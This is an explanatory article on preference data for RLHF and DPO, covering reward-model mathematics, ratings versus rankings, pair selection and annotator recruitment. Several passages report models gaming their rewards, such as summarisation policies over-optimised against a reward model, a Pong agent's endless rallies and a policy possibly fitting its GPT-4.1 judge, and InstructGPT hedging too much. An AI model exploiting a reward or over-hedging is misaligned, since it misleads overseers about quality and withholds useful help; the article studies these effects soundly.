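# Preference Data for RLHF: Human Labels, AI Labels and the Reliability of Rankings

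## What preference data is and how it trains a model

Preference data records which of several responses to the same prompt a judge found better. Developers use it late in training, once a language model can write fluently and follow instructions, to improve qualities such as helpfulness, tone and caution. The basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The judge may be a person (an annotator) or another language model (an AI labeller). The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people are the judges, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model is.

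*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. The response from Google's Flan-T5-XXL is just "Jacob Zuma". The response from OpenAI's GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response, and that choice is all the pair contributes to training.

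### The pipeline

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then learns to imitate example responses. SFT teaches a model to follow instructions, but good examples are expensive to write, and there is rarely one correct response to copy for qualities such as politeness or harmlessness.

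Preference training starts from the SFT model. The standard version comes from OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They proceeded in three steps:

1. Annotators wrote example responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, an annotator ranked between four and nine sampled responses. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. From these pairs the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score.
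3. The model in training, known as the policy, then answered prompts from a set of 31,000 that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the policy towards answers with higher scores.

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply, so annotators label a limited set of responses and the reward model estimates their preferences for the rest. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat, with new comparisons of responses from the improved policy.

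### Why comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a number to maximise, and nobody has a formula that computes how good a response is. Lambert treats this as the core problem in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and preference data as the proxy that developers use instead. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) say that human feedback has its greatest advantage where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

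Judging an output is also usually easier than producing one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. No person can demonstrate a backflip in that body, and it is unclear how to write a reward function for one, but anyone can watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. After 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip repeatedly and land upright. The gap is smaller for text because people can write good answers themselves, but comparing two drafts still takes less skill and time than writing a better one.

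Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than absolute scores, such as a mark out of ten, because people gave comparisons more consistently. They also used simulated feedback to test whether the reward model learned better from comparisons or from the true reward totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, but neither was consistently better on Atari video games. The case for comparisons therefore depends more on people's consistency than on comparisons being better training data in general.

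### From labels to scores

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It holds that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that an annotator would choose A. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, converting the gap between two players' ratings into the odds that one beats the other.

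Training adjusts the scores so that the choices annotators actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, and $\sigma$ the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) from the formula above.

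| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance of choosing A | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A label that contradicts a confident prediction produces a large loss and changes the scores a good deal. When the reward model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, a label for B changes the two scores about 2.7 times as much as a label for A would. These larger updates let the reward model correct its mistakes, but they also make wrong labels damaging.

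Because only differences enter the formula, scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. A reward of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself. Comparing responses to the same prompt also doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. Developers usually set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the example responses their annotators wrote averaged zero.

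Bai and colleagues checked the predicted percentages against real choices. They found close agreement for reward models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, and slight under-confidence for those also trained on comparisons of harmfulness. The formula implies that mistakes vanish as the gap in quality grows, but a tired annotator can click the wrong button even on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and caps predictions at 95%.

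### Two ways to use the pairs

In RLHF proper the policy does not simply maximise the score. The reward also contains a penalty for moving away from the SFT model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the SFT model give to the response, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the SFT model to produce some response, the penalty lowers that response's reward by 0.23. The penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and close to the kind the reward model learned to judge.

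In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, varying the strength of the penalty that limited optimisation. Annotators compared the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the annotators' preferences. A reward model is an approximation built from limited data, so a policy optimised strongly enough against it will produce outputs that it scores wrongly.

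Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the same penalised objective. Its ideal solution has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each response (the reference is normally the SFT model), multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

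$$r(x,y) = \beta \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ takes a great deal of computation, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so the term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one response's reward from the other's. The loss from the previous section can then use the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores.

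At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every ratio of their probabilities is 1 and the predicted chance of the annotator's choice is 50%. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, the implied gap in scores is 0.14 and the predicted chance rises to 53%. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly where the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order.

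Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates no new responses during training, so *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning. DPO and PPO still rely on the same preference labels, and errors in those labels have the same consequences for both.

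### What a label leaves out

A label records which response the annotator chose, but not why. In the South African example, the annotator may have preferred the correct name, the fuller sentence, the polite warning about outdated information, or all three. A reward model trained only on choices has to infer from many other pairs which of these features mattered, and it can get this wrong. Training often discards the strength of a preference too. Bai and colleagues let annotators indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but left out the weakest preferences and gave all the remaining comparisons equal weight.

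Lambert points out that the "chosen" response is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all the responses, including the chosen one, may be wrong. Annotators can also miss errors. Bai and colleagues told their annotators that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the annotators often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

Reward models can learn this preference for answers that merely look good. In one test, the researchers wrote two answers by hand to a question about how US presidential elections work. The better answer admitted ignorance, while the worse one was detailed and fluent but gave the wrong number of electors. The reward models strongly preferred the worse answer. The example may overstate how often this happens in practice, because the reward models had trained only on text from language models.

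### A short history

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method on Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. They also found that labels go out of date. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had not been trained on the behaviour that the later policy produced.

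Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summarisation at scale and released 64,832 comparisons. Annotators preferred summaries from the team's 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the original Reddit posters 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only by imitation. At 6.7 billion parameters, longer summaries accounted for about a third of the advantage over imitation.

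With InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to almost anything that users might ask. Annotators preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues had fitted the model mostly to the preferences of their roughly 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and they did not present these as "human values" in general.

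Anthropic's first assistant followed within weeks. Its annotators held open-ended conversations with the model and chose between two responses at each turn. In the last phase of the project, the team retrained the model about once a week on new comparisons. In December of the same year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced some of the annotators with a language model, which compared responses to harmful prompts according to about ten written principles. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Both sets of labels went into one reward model, which then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. The team also changed the earlier supervised stage. A model critiqued and revised its own responses to harmful prompts, guided by written principles, and the team used the revised responses for fine-tuning.

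### Where preference labels still matter

As of 2026, automatic checks supply much of the reward in mathematics and programming. A program compares an answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, advises developers to make a task checkable whenever they can. A program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is harder for a policy to exploit than a learned reward model. But the guide says that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked, and it still recommends learned rewards there.

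Developers' reports separate tasks with a known answer from tasks judged by preference. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images and text, describes strict correctness checks for the first kind and learned preference models for open-ended writing. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists human preference as one of seven areas of reinforcement learning, alongside mathematics, code and tool use.

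Preference training and training on automatic checks overlap. Automatic checks can produce preference pairs, with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. The two kinds of reward can also be combined. *G3PO* (2026) compared training on verifiable rewards, on preference-based rewards and on both together, using seven mathematics benchmarks. Verifiable rewards did slightly better than preference-based rewards on school-level problems, and the two were close on competition problems. The combination beat either one alone on every benchmark. This is only one study, limited to mathematics, but it is some evidence that preference labels are useful even where automatic checks exist.

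Rubrics are now an alternative to preference labels on open-ended tasks. A rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, an AI judge assesses each one, and the results are combined into a reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds such criteria in the reports on several large Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, whose criteria for chat and role-play include creativity and coherence. Rubrics supply some of the reasons that a preference label alone omits, but they also make training depend heavily on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges.

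Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not publicly known and that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

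## Choosing the prompts, the responses and the question

Before anyone labels a pair, developers decide which prompts to use, whose responses to compare, and what to ask the labellers. Careful labelling cannot make up for poor choices at this stage, because the reward model learns only from the resulting comparisons.

### Prompts

Prompts determine which tasks the reward model learns to judge. The natural source is requests from real users, which a new kind of model doesn't have yet. Customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues had annotators write the first InstructGPT prompts. Some of these prompts set an arbitrary task, some gave an instruction with several worked examples, and some were based on uses that customers had described when applying for access. Later, most prompts came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. The team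 removed near-duplicates and personal information, and took no more than 200 prompts from any one user. About 46% of the prompts in the comparison data asked the model to generate text, such as a story, while only 3.5% asked it to classify something.

An annotator who judges answers to someone else's prompt has to guess what that person wanted. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to infer the user's intention and skip prompts that were too unclear, but acknowledged that annotators could still misread that intention. A person who judges answers to their own prompt, as in Anthropic's first assistant project, doesn't have to guess, but may favour an answer that flatters them or agrees with a view they expressed in the prompt. Lambert treats whether to separate the two roles as an open question, which he credits to John Schulman, the lead developer of PPO. Separating them is also awkward in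 long conversations, which cannot continue until someone has chosen a response.

### Responses from the policy or from a pool

Developers can sample responses from the model they are training or take them from datasets such as UltraFeedback, which pools responses from many models. Preference data is on-policy if the responses come from the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly refers to data from the latest version of the model, but Lambert notes that its use for preference data is looser and includes responses from closely related models, such as an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model).

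As the Pong experiment showed, preference data becomes outdated when training moves the policy away from the behaviour that annotators judged. DPO has the same problem when its pairs are fixed, because late in training they may consist of responses the policy would no longer write and include no examples of its current mistakes. *Online DPO*, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a hybrid, addresses this by generating new pairs during training.

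Collecting new pairs during training is expensive because each pair needs a new label. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper compromise, in which developers generate one batch of responses from the policy before training starts and mix it with older data. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), teams repeatedly update their preference data and reward models in production.

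Experiments mostly favour on-policy data, though in one of them a mixture of on-policy and off-policy data gave a higher win rate. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared reward models trained on pairs of responses from the policy, a small Qwen model, with ones trained on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. After reinforcement learning, the policy's win rate was 26.8% with its own responses and 22.4% with Gemini's. Using both raised it to 30.7% but did not improve results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. GPT-4.1 both labelled the pairs and judged the win rates, so the mixture may have trained the policy to score well with GPT-4.1 without making its answers better.

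Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) report the exception in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They trained three models with DPO, comparing UltraFeedback's pooled responses with each model's own and using the same AI labeller for both. The table gives win rates, adjusted for response length, on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following.

| Model | Before training | After training on pooled responses | After training on its own responses |
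|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, after SFT only | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from the pool, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from the pool. But once Zephyr had trained on the pool, a second round on its own responses took it to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on the pool. Sun and colleagues infer that a model needs varied responses early on and high-quality ones later. A weak model's own samples may contain too few good answers to learn from. All three models are small, but the results suggest starting a weak model on pooled responses and then moving to its own.

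In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that the reward model, too, has to suit the policy. Their benchmark measures how well a reward model picks out correct responses. They used each of 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Nine reward models from the policy's family, with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69, raised the policy's average on nine tasks from 54.1 to around 60. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark score, 72.9, but left the policy at only 54.5. The same reward model did best when used only to choose the best of 16 finished responses, so its rankings were not poor in general.

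Prompts also mattered. Two reward models from the right family, but trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, gave averages of 57.0 and 58.5. Lambert, a co-author, cites this work as evidence for on-policy data. But Malik and colleagues varied the reward model's starting point and its training data without isolating the effect of who wrote the responses, so the study is better evidence for matching the reward model and its prompts to the policy.

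### How many responses to compare

A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, because each response pairs with K−1 others and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Ranking nine responses is much quicker than making the 36 comparisons separately, but it gives less information. With four responses, six independent comparisons have 64 possible outcomes, while a ranking has only 24. Errors also spread across pairs, so an annotator who misreads one of the four responses may get three of the six pairs wrong.

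Ouyang and colleagues found that these overlaps damaged training. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it fitted the particular responses too closely and judged new ones worse. Each of nine responses could contribute to eight separate updates. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses:

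$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Lambert explains that without the averaging, prompts with more responses would dominate. A prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four. Grouping also saves computation, because the reward model processes each response once instead of once for every pair that contains it.

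### Ratings or rankings

Annotators can rate each response separately, for example from 1 to 5, or compare responses with one another. Ratings need fewer judgements, since five responses take five ratings but ten pairwise comparisons. They can also show that both responses in a pair are bad. Even so, Lambert reports that training on rankings is the common practice.

One reason is that people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were extreme (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. When annotators compared pairs instead, their rankings were closer to the group's consensus. AI labellers have a related problem. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate responses from 1 to 10, the models often gave several responses the same score.

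Ratings and rankings of the same responses often conflict. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both and turned the ratings into rankings. The two methods gave different results for 59% of comparisons by people and 58% of those by GPT-3.5. Ties account for most of the disagreement. People rated the two responses equally in 41% of pairs and judged them equal in 31% when comparing them directly, often for different pairs. When both methods produced a winner from people's judgments, it was the same response about 66% of the time. The two methods produced opposite winners in 14% of all human comparisons.

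The choice between ratings and rankings can also affect which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues used reward models trained on each kind of data to select the best of 64 responses. When people compared the results, the gain over the original model was 11.2 percentage points for the reward model trained on rankings and 5.3 for the one trained on ratings. When people rated the results instead, the two gains were close, with the model trained on ratings slightly ahead.

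Ratings and rankings can complement each other. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked annotators to rate two responses and then compare them. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. On the original RewardBench, the best reward model trained only on ratings scored 93.0%, and the best trained only on comparisons scored 92.7%. A model trained on the ratings and then on the comparisons scored 93.7%, and 94.1% with one further refinement.

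### Ties and multiple criteria

A tie option lets annotators avoid difficult comparisons. Wang and colleagues left it out to discourage this, and offered three strengths of preference in each direction plus "neither response is valid". The guidelines for *Aya Model* (2024), a multilingual language model, allowed ties only when annotators could not decide, and separated "both good" from "both bad". *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* found that annotators who gave more ties agreed less with the consensus, which offers some support for limiting them.

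Some responses are equally good. One test prompt in RewardBench 2 asks for a colour of the rainbow, and nobody has a sound reason to prefer "red" to "green". Forcing a choice there creates an arbitrary label. Forcing a choice also doesn't remove ties from the dataset, because annotators can disagree. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of pairs averaged out to no preference for this reason, and Wang and colleagues dropped them.

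Developers also decide whether to ask for one overall verdict or for judgements on several criteria. Separate ratings can show why a response did badly. Wang and colleagues collected ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on all five scored 92.4% on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0% for a model trained on helpfulness alone.

Annotators who give an overall verdict need a rule for cases where criteria conflict. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same annotator could therefore follow the instructions both times and still choose different responses.

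### What a binary label loses

Many projects collect graded preferences and then reduce them to a winner and a loser. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the example of Llama 3 in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. Annotators graded the preferred response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Meta merged the top two grades and discarded the pairs in the other two, so annotators spent time on close comparisons that were not used in training.

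A soft label keeps the grade by giving it a probability. If $p$ is the probability that A is better and $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's, the loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

If "slightly better" means $p$ = 0.75, the loss is lowest, at 0.56, when A's score is 1.1 higher than B's. At that gap, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 75% chance of choosing A. Widening the gap to 3 raises the loss to 0.80. With a binary label, the same change lowers the loss from 0.29 to 0.05. Binary training therefore keeps pushing the two scores apart, even when the annotator saw only a slight difference.

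Binary labels can recover the right probability if enough people label each pair, but most projects collect only a few labels. If 75% of people prefer A, four annotators will all choose A almost a third of the time, and it will then look as if nobody prefers B. Liu and colleagues prove that graded and binary labels lead to the same average loss, provided that the grades match the true share of people on average, but finer grades vary less in small samples. In their experiments, finer grades improved accuracy, and so did including some tied pairs. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the grade a clear meaning, but annotators then have to predict other people's opinions as well as form their own.

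Other methods change the loss according to the grade. Llama 2's developers required a larger gap in scores for stronger preferences, while Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3. On RewardBench, requiring a larger gap gave 91.5% accuracy, the same as ordinary binary training, while multiplying the loss gave 92.7%.

All these numbers are somewhat arbitrary, so *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had the reward model learn them from the data. The method divides score differences into intervals, one for each grade, and learns the boundaries along with the scores. In one test it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for binary training, and the average size of its errors fell by 87%. Some of that fall may reflect a narrower range of scores, because the method penalises large boundary values. Its advantage over other ways of using grades was less consistent,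 and the main version had the best average in seven of twelve comparisons.

### Which pairs to label

With a limited budget, developers want pairs whose labels will improve the reward model most. Liu, Shi and Sun measure this with Fisher information, which expresses how much a label is expected to narrow down the model's parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, and $\Delta\phi$ is the difference in features between two responses, the information from one comparison is

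$$I = p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that annotators choose A. For a single feature with a weight of 1, a difference of 0.1 gives information of only 0.002, because the responses are almost identical. A difference of 2.4 gives 0.44, but a difference of 8 gives only 0.02, because almost everyone would choose the same response. With many features, the most informative pairs are responses that are about equally good but very different, such as a short, blunt answer and a long, gentle one. The label then shows how people trade one quality off against another.

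The formula assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes annotators' uncertainty correctly. Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and rankings conflicted more often when the responses seemed close in quality, and that annotators disagreed more on those pairs. Developers may therefore discard some of the close pairs that the theory recommends. They could instead collect several labels for each close pair, but this uses up the budget faster.

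Choosing pairs one at a time can also produce many that provide the same information. Optimal design avoids this by choosing the whole set together. The D-optimal version adds up the information matrices of the chosen pairs and maximises the logarithm of the determinant of the total. A set scores badly if it leaves any direction in the feature space almost untested.

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends this to lists of responses and shows why random selection can fail. In its example, all the questions test the same features except one, which tests another. With 1,000 questions and 1,000 ratings of whole lists, random selection would pick the unusual question about once, while the D-optimal design would give it half the ratings. In experiments on question-answering data, the method ordered responses more accurately than the alternatives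 tested.

Mukherjee and colleagues choose the whole set before collecting any labels. Active selection instead updates the reward model as labels arrive and picks the comparisons with the most uncertain predictions. Both approaches need a good estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Liu, Shi and Sun caution that optimal design often relies on simplified approximations of the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how well these work for deep networks.

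### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose a user asks, "Why do we have seasons?" The developers sample four responses from the SFT model:

- A explains that the Earth's axis is tilted and why the two hemispheres have opposite seasons.
- B gives the tilt as the cause in one sentence.
- C explains fluently, but wrongly, that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer.
- D describes the seasons of a television series.

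The annotator ranks them A, B, C, D. The current reward model gives them scores of 1.0, 0.8, 1.3 and −1.5, so it wrongly puts C first. The ranking yields six pairs:

| Chosen | Rejected | Chosen score minus rejected score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| A | C | −0.3 | 0.85 |
| A | D | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| B | C | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| B | D | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| C | D | 2.8 | 0.06 |

The developers keep the six pairs together and average their losses, which gives 0.44. The two pairs that reject C account for 69% of the total loss, so the update mainly lowers C's score relative to A and B. The three pairs that contain D account for 9%, because the reward model already ranks D last. If the annotator marks A as only slightly better than B, a soft label of 0.75 keeps training from pushing their scores too far apart.

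Some projects keep just one pair per prompt. Lambert describes a method, used with UltraFeedback, that pairs the top response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. For this prompt, it would have only a one-in-three chance of selecting A and C, the pair that corrects the reward model's mistake about the best answer.

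## Collecting labels from people

Once developers have prompts and responses, they need people to compare the responses. Whom they should hire and what instructions they should give depend on what an annotator's answer is meant to represent, which most projects never state.

### What an annotator's answer stands for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, extension, annotators apply the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to judge, so developers can overrule any label they disagree with. In the second, evidence, annotators know something the developers don't, so their answers give the developers a reason to change their minds. The evidence can concern a fact, such as whether a drug dosage is correct, or a community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. In the third, authority,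 the annotators' choices count because they act as a representative sample of the public, with some right to decide how a model behaves.

| Role of the answer | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Which response best fits company policy? | As error |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Mostly as error |
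| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | As information, by recording the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | As a real difference, to settle by a fair rule |

The same person may give different labels in different roles. Suppose an annotator enjoys a crude joke, thinks most people would dislike it, and knows that company policy forbids it. If told to choose the "less harmful" response, this annotator wouldn't know which of the three views to report. Coyne suggests that many instructions have this flaw and that it may partly explain why annotators often disagree, but offers no experimental test.

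Annotators cannot represent the public if developers remove the ones they disagree with. Developers who do this and still present the labels as the public's view appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control of it.

Coyne therefore recommends collecting labels separately for different qualities. Developers could use extension for a chatbot's tone, expert evidence for medical facts, and authority for whether a model should take a position on a disputed election. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts when the qualities conflict. Authority is also rare. Coyne's two clearest examples are methods that change how a system weighs labels already collected, and none of the three projects compared below recruited a representative sample.

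### Recruitment, instructions and checks

Developers find annotators on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork, or through vendors such as Scale AI, which recruit and manage the workforce. On crowdsourcing sites, screening often starts with workers' profiles. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study in which people labelled quotations by theme, accepted only Prolific workers in the US or UK who had English as a first language, some college education and an approval rating of at least 95%. It also tested the workers on four quotations that had produced very high agreement in a trial round.

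Poor screening makes usable labels more expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) used crowd workers to judge whether "they" referred to one person or several, and discarded the work of 23 out of 41. The labels cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 in a small pilot and were more accurate, although the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Preference labelling is a different task, but paying for unusable labels raises its cost in the same way.

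Annotators then need written instructions, which can affect the finished model in ways the developers did not intend. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. Its response to a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin was that nobody could predict the result accurately. The team also stopped asking whether a response was "potentially harmful", because annotators had to speculate about how people would use it, and instead asked more specific questions, such as whether the response denigrated a protected group.

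Whether annotators are asked to choose the better or the worse response also matters. To collect data on harmlessness, Bai and colleagues asked annotators to provoke the model and choose the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised other developers to have annotators choose the better response.

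Practice tasks show whether annotators have understood the instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators for the first of NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets had passed a training course and preliminary assignments. Once labelling begins, several people may judge the same item. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on what AI agents should disclose, collected at least two labels for each training item and at least three for each test item, adding more when there was no clear majority.

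To find weak annotators, researchers usually label a small set of items themselves, mix these "golden" items into everyone's work and compare the answers. They also check how often annotators agree with one another. Bai and colleagues could not easily adapt these checks to open-ended conversations. When they had annotators review each other's work, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the choice between responses was harder. Removing everyone with a low score could have removed some of the most useful annotators.

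Annotators' written explanations can also be used to check the quality of their work. In *PrivacyAlign*, a language model flagged vague or low-quality explanations, and the researchers then reviewed annotators with many flags. If they confirmed that someone's work was poor, they deleted all of that person's labels, including those whose explanations had not been flagged. They also looked for annotators who had clearly rushed.

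### Buying labels from a vendor

Large developers often buy labels under contract. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, in the textbook cited earlier, describes a typical contract of about six weeks, with a new batch of labels each week. The buyer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions. They use the early batches to correct misunderstandings, and the buyer expects to discard more of these labels than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

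Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000. The buyer needs its training and evaluation systems ready before the first delivery, because it can't tell the vendor what to change until it has tried the data. Preference data also goes out of date, so delays make it less useful. Contracts are hard to postpone because vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and programming.

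Lambert reports that some preference data vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and that standard terms often prohibit buyers from releasing the data. Developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used in a final model. This is one insider's account, but it helps explain why many new teams turn to AI labels or existing reward models.

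### Three projects compared

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic's first assistant (2022) | HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 40 | About 30 regulars and a larger occasional group | Over 6,400, in 77 countries and regions |
| Hired through | Upwork and Scale AI | MTurk and Upwork | Scale AI and Translated |
| Screening | Tests, including agreement with researchers | Spot-checks of writing | Degrees, work experience or fluency for specialist tasks |
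| Guidance | Detailed rules and a shared chat room | Mostly the annotator's own judgement | Detailed rules with ranked criteria |
| Labels per comparison | Usually one | One, from the person in the conversation | Three to five |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, and Ouyang and colleagues largely say the same, writing that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They compared candidate labelers' rankings and flagging of sensitive content with their own, aiming for about 75% agreement on each. They also scored the candidates' answers to sensitive prompts, aiming for six out of seven.

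As a further hiring criterion, the team asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech, because it wanted a wide range of knowledge but could not legally hire by demographic group. It kept the group of annotators small so that they and the researchers could communicate closely.

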